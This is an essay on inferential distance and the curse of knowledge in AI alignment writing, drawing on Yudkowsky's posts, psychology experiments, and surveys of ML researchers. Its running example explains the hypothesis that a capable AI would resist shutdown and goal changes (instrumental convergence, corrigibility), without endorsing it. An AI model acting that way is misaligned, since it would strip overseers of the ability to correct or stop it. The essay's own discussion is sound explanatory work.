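# Inferential distance: writing about AI alignment for readers who lack the background

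## What inferential distance is

Inferential distance is the concepts and reasoning steps a reader still needs to understand and judge a point. The term goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), a blog post about why experts explain things badly. The idea applies to any subject that requires a lot of background. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is a hard case because much of the writing on it developed on two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, whose regulars share a vocabulary and have read many of the same posts.

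A newcomer to either forum might run into a sentence like this:

> By instrumental convergence, a capable optimizer will resist shutdown whatever its utility function, so corrigibility will not come for free.

Nobody posted this exact sentence (call it the sample sentence), but no regular would find it odd. A regular gets through it in a few seconds and may think it rather obvious. A good lawyer or biologist who has never visited the forums stalls on the second word. In plain words it comes to this:

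> An AI system that is good at achieving its goals will try to stop people from switching it off, whatever those goals are, because it can't achieve them once it is off. So developers cannot count on a capable system letting people switch it off or correct it; they will have to find a way to build that in.

That is three times as long, and it includes a "because" clause. The original uses the name "instrumental convergence" in place of the reason.

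An optimizer is a system that searches through possible actions for the ones whose results score best by some measure. That measure is called a utility function, and it gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. When the system is unsure what an action will lead to, it weights each outcome's number by the outcome's probability. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o), and the optimizer picks the action with the largest sum. A utility function can give high numbers to any kind of outcome, such as more stamps, more paperclips or better human health.

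Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable systems with very different final goals would pursue much the same intermediate goals. AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?*, an article for newcomers, illustrates the two kinds of goal with someone who donates to a charity for the poor. The donor's final, or "terminal", goal is for people to be better off. Donating is only a means to that, an "instrumental" goal, and the donor would stop if they found the money did no good. If an AI's final goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, then staying switched on, getting money and better technology, and keeping anyone from changing its goal would all help it make them. Most of these would also help an AI whose final goal was stamps instead.

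Corrigibility is a system's readiness to accept correction. The Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility* entry describes a corrigible agent as one that does not interfere with attempts to correct it or to correct its makers' mistakes in building it. Arbital's *Corrigibility*, a copy of the entry on another site, states more plainly that a corrigible AI lets people shut it down, even though it can then no longer pursue its goals. The claim that corrigibility "will not come for free" is a prediction that making a system capable won't also make it corrigible.

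The word "whatever" in the sample sentence is too strong, since a system whose only goal was to be off would hardly resist being shut down. AISafety.info refers to a wide variety of goals, and the Alignment Forum refers to most utility functions. Newcomers can't supply this qualification for themselves, as regular readers do.

### One step back when two are needed

The LessWrong wiki defines the inferential distance between two people as the number of steps or concepts they need to share before one can get a particular point across to the other. A text's inferential distance therefore depends on the reader. A machine learning engineer may know optimizers and utility functions from work and need only the other two terms in the sample sentence explained. A legislator's aide probably needs all four explained, plus some reason to think that future AI systems will behave like optimizers.

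Acton (2017), in *An intuitive explanation of inferential distance*, pictures a person's beliefs as a network in which each belief is connected to the ones it depends on. In Acton's example, a speaker tells someone who has never heard of trees that apples grow on trees. The speaker expects to add one belief to the listener's network but has to add two, first the one about trees and then the one about apples, which depends on it. The network illustrates well why order matters, but it is less useful for measuring inferential distance, because the steps have no agreed unit and a writer could divide the same argument into four steps or forty.

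Yudkowsky posted *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* on October 22, 2007. Its complaint is that explainers who notice a puzzled listener do back up, but only by one step, when they need to back up by two or more. Listeners make a matching mistake. They expect to see the support for a claim at once, and when they don't see it they conclude that there isn't any. (Yudkowsky traces both habits to life in small hunter-gatherer bands, where everyone had the same background.)

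The post's main example is a biologist defending the theory of evolution. The biologist can justify it to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, and the physicist will find that persuasive, having learned from the history of physics how important simplicity has been in choosing between theories. To someone without that training, "it's the simplest explanation" sounds like a mildly interesting remark. It doesn't help anyone fix a car or understand office politics, so the layperson sees no reason it should settle where species came from. The layperson decides that the biologist is arrogant and infatuated with a theory, while the biologist, having given what felt like the decisive reason, decides that nonscientists are idiots. In the version on LessWrong's wiki, an explainer who wants to do better has to cover what evidence is and why some kinds count for more than others, well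 before getting to fossils, and is unlikely to finish in one short conversation.

Yudkowsky recommends starting the argument from something the audience already knows or accepts and building each later statement on earlier ones. If you don't go back far enough, he writes, you are "just talking to yourself". Telling people that they are a dozen steps away from understanding you sounds condescending, so the explainer has to cover those steps without drawing attention to them.

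All of this rests on one person's observation of failed explanations. The post contains no data, and the biologist is imaginary. But its description of how such conversations go wrong is easy to recognize.

### Undefined terms, skipped steps and borrowed weight

The biologist could fail the layperson in several ways, which need different fixes. A writer can leave a term undefined or skip a step in the argument. A writer can also define every term and state every step, but still give a consideration more weight than the reader has reason to. The appeal to the "simplest explanation" fails in this last way.

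*AGI Ruin* has examples of all three. Yudkowsky, who works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published this list of 43 points in 2022 to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can) would probably kill everyone. He wrote it for people who already knew the basics, so these are failures only for newcomers.

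Item 24 uses undefined terms when Yudkowsky describes one route to alignment as building a "CEV-style Sovereign". CEV is short for coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal of his that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. He uses the abbreviation three times in the item without giving the full name, but a reader can at least see that it is undefined and look it up. "Sovereign" is a worse problem because it is an ordinary word with a special meaning (roughly, an AI that acts on its own judgment and takes no orders), so a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

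The skipped step comes one item earlier, close to the sample sentence. Yudkowsky writes that corrigibility goes against reasoning about consequences, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The line originated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it is true that a robot that is off can't bring coffee. But before the robot would fight the person reaching for the switch, it would also have to understand what the switch does, be able to interfere, and want the coffee more than anything that would count against interfering, such as doing as it is told.

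The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds the same gap in a much more careful text, Nick Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence. Thorstad separates the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants, for a wide range of goals, from the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom joins the two with the word "implying". Thorstad objects that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Defenders of the argument have replies, but a reader who meets only the quip sees neither those replies nor the step from the first claim to the second, and there is no unfamiliar word to alert them that a step is missing.

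Items 15 and 16 get some of their force from background they don't supply. Natural selection shaped humans only to leave descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky argues from this that training a system hard on a target does not give it that target as its own goal. He stresses that this is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, and he says people will "rationalize" by objecting that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) works differently from evolution. He also mentions deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again, but doesn't give them there. Someone who has thought about those reasons for years may well find the case of evolution close to decisive. A machine learning researcher who meets it for the first time sees a single example, from a different process, and an author who seems oddly sure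 of himself. The argument may be as good as Yudkowsky thinks, but the researcher can't tell yet.

The sample sentence contains all three failures in twenty words. It uses "corrigibility" without explaining it, goes from what would be useful to what the system will do without giving the step between, and opens with "By instrumental convergence" as if naming the idea proved the claim.

### Aiming low, and why nodding proves little

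Yudkowsky's *Illusion of Transparency* (2007), published two days before the post on inferential distance, describes the belief that one's meaning is plainer to others than it is. A writer rereading a draft already knows what every sentence is meant to convey, and so finds the intended meaning whether or not the words would lead anyone else to it. A writer's own sense that a draft is clear enough is therefore a poor guide to whether others will understand it.

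Yudkowsky's *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!* (2007) therefore advises pitching an explanation several grades below the level that feels right. He had written an introduction to Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, for elementary school students. The fan mail came from confused undergraduates, journalists and professors in other fields. He later saw that he had assumed readers knew what a probability was, had given no more than one example of each idea, and had set no exercises. A commenter pointed out that the piece starts by asking for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, if 1 percent of women have it and the test is positive for 80 percent of those who do and 9.6 percent of those who don't. The answer is just under 8 percent. Yudkowsky replied that he could have solved the problem at seven, and that he had adjusted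 for other children being worse at math, but not nearly enough.

His other example is the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who wrote an account of his field for outsiders at a much lower technical level than usual. It became one of his most popular papers among specialists.

This evidence is two anecdotes about who liked a text, not who understood it. Yudkowsky also reports about as many complaints that the Bayes piece was too long as that it was too short. I would take the direction of the advice seriously, but not how large a correction it recommends.

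The economist Robin Hanson commented that the best way to aim an explanation is to get feedback from the intended audience, which teachers get and writers mostly don't. Yudkowsky replied the next day with *Double Illusion of Transparency* (2007), which describes a case where feedback went wrong. In December 2002 he was explaining in an online chat channel how the use of words is Bayesian inference in disguise. One listener didn't follow, though he had been enthusiastically telling people that Bayes was "the secret of the universe", Yudkowsky's own phrase. In a private chat, Yudkowsky went back to the immediate prerequisites, which the listener didn't follow either, and then all the way to Bayes' theorem. The man could not use it to work out how likely a fruit is to be a banana given that it is yellow. He kept confusing that with how likely a banana is to be yellow.

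The probability of A given B can be very different from the probability of B given A. Suppose a crate holds 100 pieces of fruit, ten of them bananas. Nine of the bananas are yellow, and so are 21 of the other pieces. A banana then has a 9 in 10 chance of being yellow, but a yellow fruit has only a 9 in 30 chance of being a banana. Bayes's theorem gives the second probability from the first: P(banana | yellow) = P(yellow | banana) × P(banana) / P(yellow) = 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.3. Anyone who can't do this calculation has not understood what Bayes's theorem is about, even if they are enthusiastic about it.

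Yudkowsky had assumed that his words conveyed his meaning, and when the listener repeated them in a slightly different order, he assumed that the listener meant the same thing. This is the double illusion of transparency, in which writer and reader both wrongly believe that the reader has understood. Agreement hides the misunderstanding because a listener who repeats the slogan seems to need no further help, whereas one who objects or looks lost shows the explainer that something is unclear. The banana question revealed the misunderstanding because the listener couldn't answer it by repeating Yudkowsky's words. On an alignment forum, the equivalent would be a reader who writes "corrigibility won't come for free" in a comment but cannot name one thing an incorrigible system would do.

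### How alignment writing acquired a canon

These posts soon added to the problem they describe. They belong to the Sequences, a long run of essays on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, first on a blog he shared with Hanson and then on LessWrong, which took over the archive. He wrote quickly, and 30 of the 31 posts in LessWrong's archive for October 2007 are his. Many people who later wrote about alignment on the forums had read the essays, or at least wrote for readers who had.

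The community has kept reading and citing these posts. Members reposted them in order for new discussion, reaching *Double Illusion of Transparency* in October 2011, and a reading group was still working through the Sequences in February 2026. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* alone, including a 2025 account of briefing lawmakers on the dangers of AI. As a result, writers assume everyone has read a canon of older posts, papers and examples.

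A link spares regular readers three paragraphs they don't need, but it sends newcomers to another text with its own inferential distance. For example, the first sentence of the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on corrigibility uses the phrase "instrumentally convergent reasoning" without explaining it. A reader who looks for an explanation may find the wiki entry *Instrumental convergence*, which describes the idea in terms of policies, partitions of strategies and a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

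Yudkowsky says in the preamble to *AGI Ruin* that he assumes readers know what instrumental convergence is and why it's true, along with "orthogonality", the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He writes that people had told him to stop re-arguing points that the readers who mattered already accepted. Anyone who lacks these ideas, or doesn't see why they hold, needs "a different introduction than this one". *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* later provided one, with ten points meant to cover "the basics". Its author had been citing Yudkowsky's list to explain why the situation looked so dangerous, but found it long and heavy on technical problems.

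## Why writers misjudge the distance

Yudkowsky knowingly left the basics out of *AGI Ruin* and told readers so. Most writers who leave out a prerequisite (a term, fact or earlier conclusion that a passage relies on) don't notice. Psychologists blame the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how many others know it or can follow reasoning that relies on it. Unlike inferential distance, the curse of knowledge is supported by decades of experiments.

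### Tapped songs and ambiguous sentences

In the most famous of these experiments, Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, gave people a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You". Each person picked a song and tapped its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would name about half of the songs, but they named only 3 of 120. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped, while the listeners heard only the taps.

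Newton's study is a doctoral dissertation from 1990, and most people know it from retellings. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* uses it to explain why lawyers give incoherent opening statements, and The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* offers it to preachers as an illustration. The gap between 50 percent and 2.5 percent is probably much larger than a writer should expect. Tapping leaves out the melody and the words, so the listener has far less to go on than a reader does. People also often say "half" when they have no idea, so the tappers may have been less confident than their estimate suggests.

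Yudkowsky's *Illusion of Transparency* describes a neater experiment. The psychologists Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly (1995) taught people a dead English idiom, "the goose hangs high". They told one group that it means the future looks good, and another that it means the future looks gloomy. Then they asked which meaning someone who had never heard the idiom would guess. Each group thought a stranger would guess the meaning it had just learned. The groups can't both be right, and they differed only in what the experimenters had told them.

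In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Anne Henly tested something closer to ordinary conversation. In 40 pairs, a speaker read ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one particular meaning to a listener. Twelve sentences had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man could have the gun. Four contained a word with two meanings, such as "letter". The experimenters warned the speakers about the ambiguity, but the speakers still overestimated how often listeners understood them.

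Speakers seem to have thought they were understood about 72 times in 100, when they were understood 61 times. These figures depend on correcting an apparent error in Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, an article from the psychologists' university. It reports that when speakers thought they had got their meaning across, they were wrong 46 percent of the time. That doesn't fit the article's other figures, because listeners misunderstood only 39 percent of the sentences overall, and speakers made the opposite mistake, thinking they had failed when they had succeeded, only 12 percent of the time. The numbers do fit if the 46 percent is a share of the misunderstood sentences. Out of 100 sentences, listeners would then misunderstand 39, and speakers would think that about 18 of those had come across. Listeners would understand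 the other 61, and speakers would recognize about 54 of those, which brings the total they thought had come across to 72. The article seems to have swapped two conditional probabilities, as Yudkowsky's listener did with the bananas.

An overestimate of 11 points is much less dramatic than Newton's result, but it is more believable as a guide to everyday communication.

Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the speakers to other people who knew which meaning was intended. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how often the listener had understood, so knowing the meaning was not enough to cause the error. Keysar's explanation is that the mental effort of speaking keeps speakers from noticing how hard their words are to interpret. If the same holds for writing, a colleague who knows what a sentence is supposed to mean may still notice that the sentence doesn't convey that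 meaning.

Listeners were overconfident too. They were as sure of themselves when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, which is the reader's half of the double illusion of transparency. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that partial familiarity with a language makes this worse. Native Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they heard Spanish than when they heard Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and the reverse was true of native Mandarin speakers. Alignment posts that use ordinary words such as "sovereign" in special senses might have a similar effect on newcomers, but this is a guess, since the experiments tested only speech.

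### Researchers who write about their own work

Tapping and reading aloud differ from writing an article. The most direct evidence on expert writers comes from *Marketing Ideas* (Warren, Farmer and colleagues, 2021), a study of marketing scholars.

In the study that bears most directly on the curse of knowledge, the team emailed 688 PhD students in marketing, of whom 47 finished. Each student wrote a paragraph about the research project they had spent the most time on and another about a fellow student's project, with instructions to make both clear to other marketing scholars. The students then rated how clear each paragraph would be to other marketing PhD students, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the paragraphs about their own research an average of 5.47 and those about a fellow student's 4.93.

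Two advanced PhD students then rated the paragraphs without knowing which was which. They gave the paragraphs about the writer's own research 4.24 and those about the colleague's research 4.51. The gap is in the direction the curse of knowledge would lead us to expect, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.23, so if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time). Familiarity made writers about half a point more confident, with no sign that readers found the result any clearer, but the study doesn't show that people write worse about what they know best.

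The study also relied on just two raters, who agreed only moderately (their scores had a correlation of 0.47). The students chose which colleague's project to describe, and may have chosen one that was easy to explain. The writers' 5.47 and the readers' 4.24 aren't directly comparable, because the writers were predicting other people's reactions and the readers were giving their own.

In a follow-up, the team taught half of a group of online workers about research on social exclusion and the other half about research on the credibility of advertisers. Everyone then proofread a report on social exclusion. The workers who had learned about social exclusion were less likely to notice sentences that would be unclear to other readers. Because the researchers decided who learned about the topic, this is stronger evidence that the knowledge caused the problem.

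This result makes the Chicago overhearers less reassuring for a writer, because they knew what one sentence was meant to convey, while the proofreaders knew the subject. An alignment researcher who asks another alignment researcher to check a draft is relying on someone who, like the proofreaders, already knows the subject.

### What a clarity algorithm can show

Warren and colleagues also scored the students' paragraphs by computer. Paragraphs about the writer's own research scored significantly lower (−0.11 on a standardized scale) than paragraphs about a colleague's (0.12). But human readers didn't reliably find a difference, and they are a better authority on clarity than an algorithm. How much weight the computer scores deserve depends on what the algorithm measures.

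The measure combines how concrete a text's words are, how often it uses phrases that introduce examples (such as "for instance"), how common its words are on the web, and the share of its sentences that avoid the passive voice. The concreteness scores come from an existing list of ratings for about 40,000 English words and phrases, in which "logo" gets 4.41 out of 5 and "equality" gets 1.41.

To test whether these features were related to understanding, the team used the algorithm to pick three published articles from each of three marketing subfields: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring and one close to average. Then 266 marketing scholars each read the first page or so of one article and reported what percentage they had understood. The mean was 82.0 percent for the clearest articles, 73.7 percent for those close to average and 68.5 percent for the least clear. Scholars who read an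 article from their own subfield reported understanding 82.4 percent, against 71.2 percent for those who read outside it. Clear writing made about as much difference as belonging to the subfield, and it seemed to help both insiders and outsiders.

One weakness of the study is that the scholars rated their own understanding, and the Chicago listeners showed that people can be just as confident when they have misunderstood. The study also used only nine articles, which may differ in ways the algorithm didn't measure, although a separate group of professors saw no significant difference in the quality of the research or the prestige of the authors. The study supports the claim that readers feel they understand prose better when it is concrete, active and uses common words, but it is weaker evidence that they actually understand it better.

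The team then scored 1,640 articles published in three leading marketing journals between 2000 and 2010, and compared the scores with citations. Articles had more citations if they used more concrete words, more examples, more common words or more active sentences, after adjusting for things like topic, length, awards and the rank of the authors' universities. The team estimated that a *Journal of Marketing* article one standard deviation above average on all four measures would get 157 more citations on Google Scholar than one with average writing. This doesn't prove that clear writing caused the citations. People who think clearly may both write better and have better ideas, and adjusting for awards only roughly accounts for how good the ideas are.

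The same analysis gives a reason to distrust the older "readability" formulas, which reward short words and sentences. Articles with better readability scores had, if anything, slightly fewer citations. The team's example is "A transaction transpired", which is shorter than a sentence about Homer buying a television from Best Buy but much harder to picture. Writers who try to clarify a text by shortening it can easily cut something readers need, such as the reason missing from the sample sentence.

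Warren and colleagues call their measures crude. The algorithm can't distinguish a helpful example from one as abstract as the idea it illustrates. It also counts a common word as easy even when a field has given it a special meaning, so it would miss "Sovereign" in *AGI Ruin*. The sample sentence would score perfectly for active voice. It would probably lose points for "corrigibility", but not for the step it skips, because the algorithm only scores words in the text.

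Such a tool is still useful for finding passages that need attention. The team had missed some abstractions in their own draft, even though they were writing a paper about unclear writing. When they ran part of the draft through the tool, it scored at the 75th percentile for concreteness compared with published articles. After they revised it, it reached the 95th.

*Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) also found that experts explain things more abstractly. When experts and beginners explained an electronic wiring task to novices, the experts made more abstract and advanced statements and fewer concrete ones. An expert might say "close the circuit" where a novice needs to hear which wire goes into which connector. According to Warren and colleagues, novices who had the more highly trained teachers made three times as many mistakes and took 50 percent longer. This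 is better evidence of harm to the learner than any of the marketing studies, because it measured what people could do afterwards rather than asking them whether they had understood.

Philosophers misjudge the distance too. Schopenhauer explained laughter as an incongruity between perception and abstract knowledge, then declined to give examples because the explanation was "so simple and easy to understand that it does not require them".

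### Why knowledge gets in the way

Psychologists have several explanations, one of which is anchoring. Raymond Nickerson (1999) argued that people estimate what someone else knows by starting from what they know themselves and adjusting. If they adjust too little, their estimate stays too close to their own knowledge. This fits his earlier finding that students who knew Napoleon came from Corsica overestimated how many other students knew it.

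Another explanation is that people mistake familiarity for obviousness. When an answer comes to mind easily, the question seems easy, even if it seems so only because the person has seen the answer before. Something similar may happen with whole arguments. The National Academies quote the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess players, on how experts come to see at once what they used to have to infer: "Abstraction is replaced by perception." This would help explain why writers skip steps. Someone who has thought about AI and shutdown for years may no longer notice that "it can't reach its goal if it is off" and "it will resist being switched off" are separate claims. De Groot was writing about skill at chess, though, and had no data on how well chess masters explain their moves.

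Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, favor a third explanation, that people mainly lack good information about what others know and so have nothing better to use than their own experience. Their four experiments are the best attempt here to tell the explanations apart.

In the first experiment, 131 students went through a list of 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. Their own scores rose from 43 percent to 88 percent, and their estimates for other students rose from 53 percent to 57 percent. A separate group of 100 students who hadn't studied had averaged 44 percent, so the overestimate grew from about 9 points to about 12 (after rounding).

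Participants also got worse at telling which questions others would find hard. The correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. This may be the more serious problem for writers. They can correct for overestimating readers by the same amount everywhere if they explain a bit more throughout, but they will explain the wrong parts if they lose track of which ones are hard.

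A second experiment showed that learning caused the growing overestimates. Participants saw the correct answers to only half of the questions, and their overestimates grew significantly only for that half. Their sense of which questions were hard got worse for both halves, so repeated exposure may impair this judgment even when people learn nothing new. Still, participants who had seen an answer were better at ranking the questions by difficulty than those who hadn't, presumably because an obscure answer is a good sign of a hard question. An expert's sense of what is difficult therefore has some value.

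The last experiment tested anchoring. If people misjudge what others know because they rely too much on their own knowledge, relying on it less should make them more accurate. Tullis and Feder had 352 students study some of the answers up to three times and others not at all. Half of the students answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, which reminded them of what they knew. The other half made all their estimates before answering any questions. The second group relied less on their own knowledge, but they had no better guide to replace it and were no better at telling easy questions from hard ones (a correlation of 0.47, against 0.48 for the first group).

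That counts against anchoring as an explanation of why people misjudge which questions are hard. It doesn't settle why they overestimate in general. Anchoring and familiarity may well both contribute, and Tullis and Feder say their data can't separate the two on that point.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the habit dates from life in hunter-gatherer bands. This could be true alongside any of the other explanations, but there is little evidence for it. Researchers have found the curse of knowledge in several cultures, as we would expect if the habit evolved, but almost any explanation based on how memory works would predict the same. A simpler explanation is that people learn to rely on their own knowledge as a guide to what their peers know because it is usually a decent one, and it fails them only when the audience changes. For example, a forum regular who assumes that other regulars know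 what a utility function is will nearly always be right.

Whether the hunter-gatherer explanation is right makes no difference to someone revising a draft, but the choice between the other explanations matters a little. If the cause is anchoring, writers should adjust further from their own knowledge. If it is familiarity, they should distrust the feeling that something is obvious. If Tullis and Feder are right, neither will help much until the writer has learned something about the readers.

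### How well the findings hold up

One well-known result in this literature has held up poorly. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) gave adults a story in which a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. She has no reason to think the violin has moved, so blue is the sensible answer. But participants who knew that the violin was now in the red container gave red a 34 percent chance on average, compared with 23 percent from those who knew only that it had moved. Their private knowledge seemed to affect their prediction of what Vicki would do.

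Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven times with 3,074 people in total. The combined effect was in the same direction as the original but less than half as large, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.20, compared with 0.47. In the largest of the seven, with over 900 people, the group averages were 22 percent and 17 percent.

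Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt count this as a failure to replicate. Birch and Bloom had only about 50 people in each group, which would have given them roughly a 17 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also question whether the task measures what it is supposed to. In two of the experiments, people who knew the violin was in a purple container gave the red one a higher chance than people who didn't know where it was, though that knowledge shouldn't have this effect. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a more recent failed replication from a collection of student projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023.

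This doesn't refute the curse of knowledge as a whole, because predicting where Vicki will look is a different task from estimating how many people know a fact, and the trivia experiments repeatedly found overestimates. But it is still a good reason to expect a modest effect. The speakers in Chicago overestimated by about 11 points and the trivia players by 9 to 12, both far less than Newton's tappers. Experts can also underestimate what laypeople know.

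These experiments don't measure how large the error is in alignment writing. Most of the participants were students judging other students, with whom they had a lot in common. A forum regular writing for a legislator's aide has much less in common with the reader and a much longer chain of ideas to explain, so the error could easily be larger.

### Why rereading doesn't help much

Rereading a draft for clarity means estimating how someone else will understand it, a task that people in these experiments did badly. There is quite a lot of evidence that trying harder doesn't work. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which warning people about the bias did not reduce it, and neither did telling them to concentrate on the other person's perspective. Rewards and penalties didn't help in a study of accounting decisions. Warren and colleagues point out that extra effort may even backfire, because each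 round of revision makes the writer more familiar with the text.

Another common suggestion is to take a break. One trial lawyer, whose advice Temple Law School passes on, recommends forgetting about a case for a weekend before returning to it. That may help a writer notice a clumsy sentence, but a weekend is too short to forget what instrumental convergence is. A longer break could make things worse. The trivia players knew they had learned the answers in the laboratory a few minutes earlier, so they could make some allowance for it. Tullis and Feder suspect that if the players had forgotten this, they would have been more likely to treat the answers as common knowledge. Someone who learned the word "corrigibility" ten years ago, and no longer remembers having to learn it, may make the same mistake.

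So a writer who finds their own draft clear has learned very little about whether a newcomer would. People's estimates of what others know improve when they have real information about them, such as what those particular people have experienced. Warren and colleagues advise scholars to give a draft to someone who doesn't already know the research, since a reader who does is likely to miss the same unclear passages as the author.

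## Finding out what the intended readers know

To find out what readers know, a writer first needs to choose a specific reader, because nobody can say what "a general audience" knows about instrumental convergence. The writer can then ask a legislator's aide, for example, or read a memo the aide has written.

Most alignment writing is for one of four kinds of reader: machine learning researchers, people who have just started to learn about alignment, alignment researchers who work on a different part of it, and educated outsiders such as the lawyer and the biologist. These readers know different subjects, so they can't usefully be ranked from least to most knowledgeable. A machine learning researcher who can train a network from scratch may never have heard of corrigibility, while a student who has spent a month on LessWrong may be able to explain it but have only a vague idea of how training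 works.

Guesses about what such groups know are easy to check. In late 2024 the AI researcher Leo Gao told some friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the biggest AI research conference, wouldn't know what AGI is. The friends couldn't agree on how unusual their circle was, so Gao went to the conference, stopped people in the hall and asked them what the letters stand for. Gao reports in *My hobby* that 24 of the 38 people who answered (63 percent) knew. Several others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

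With only 38 answers, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 47 to 77 percent, even if Gao had picked people at random. But asking what AGI stands for was a good way to test whether people knew the term, since people asked only whether they have heard of it might say yes just to be polite.

### What machine learning researchers recognize

The best figures on familiarity with terms like those in the sample sentence come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. All the respondents had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year.

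Respondents rated their knowledge of four alignment concepts as "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well". One concept was scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

| Concept | Know it well or a fair amount | Know a little | Only heard of it, or never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 20% | 33% |
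| Scalable oversight | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 16% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 15% | 77% |

Field reports the first and last columns, and the middle one is what remains.

Twenty-one percent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the paper's abstract mistakenly states that only 21 percent "had heard of" it. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had too. The same mistake appears in the discussion section, about coherent extrapolated volition.

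The slip has little effect on whether a writer should explain instrumental convergence, since most of these readers need the explanation either way. It matters more for how to introduce the idea, because readers who have only heard of it, unlike those who never have, may have picked up a garbled version or a low opinion of the people who use the term.

The figures are also imprecise. Twenty-one percent of 111 is about 23 people, so chance alone could have moved the result several points either way. The bigger worry is the 90 percent who didn't respond. Field suspects people already interested in AI safety were more likely to take part and skeptics less likely. If so, the true shares among NeurIPS authors are lower.

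The respondents also rated their own knowledge, and people who say they know a concept well don't always mean the same thing by it. For example, Field's appendix defines instrumental convergence as a tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals "regardless of their primary objectives", which is as strong as the "whatever" in the sample sentence. Readers who learned this strong definition may be surprised by a text that uses the weaker one.

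A reader can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives toward self-preservation, though most of them barely knew the term for the argument. These readers may need only a short clause connecting the term to what they already believe.

Familiarity may well have risen since, because AI now gets much more attention, but no later survey seems to have asked machine learning researchers about the same terms. More safety research would not necessarily make all four better known. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by subject and found that the share on agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed agents, fell from 17.6 percent in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. The share on interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56 to 33 percent, while the share on attacking, defending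 and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent.

The 2020 shares probably come from a few dozen papers (6 out of 34 would give 17.6 percent), so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, much of the forum discussion of utility functions and corrigibility belongs to agent foundations. A researcher who came to safety through recent conference papers has probably come across red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) but may never have needed the phrase "instrumental convergence".

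### When a passage needs two concepts at once

Most passages rely on more than one prerequisite. Suppose a writer tells machine learning researchers that instrumental convergence makes the alignment problem harder as systems become more capable. A reader has to know what both "instrumental convergence" and "the alignment problem" mean to follow this without help.

In Field's sample, 47 percent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, and 21 percent knew instrumental convergence that well. So at most 21 percent knew both concepts well enough to be fully prepared for the passage. If knowing one concept had nothing to do with knowing the other, the share would be 0.47 × 0.21, or about 10 percent.

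The true figure is probably much closer to 21 than to 10, because the two concepts come from the same literature and hardly anyone learns about instrumental convergence without meeting the alignment problem. Even at the maximum of 21, about four in five readers would be unfamiliar with at least one of the concepts. If the passage also mentioned coherent extrapolated volition, at most 8 percent of readers, or about nine people, would know all three.

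The least familiar concept limits how many readers can follow the passage, so it is the one to explain first. Explaining instrumental convergence would raise that limit from 21 percent of readers to 47 percent, while explaining the alignment problem instead would leave it at 21 percent.

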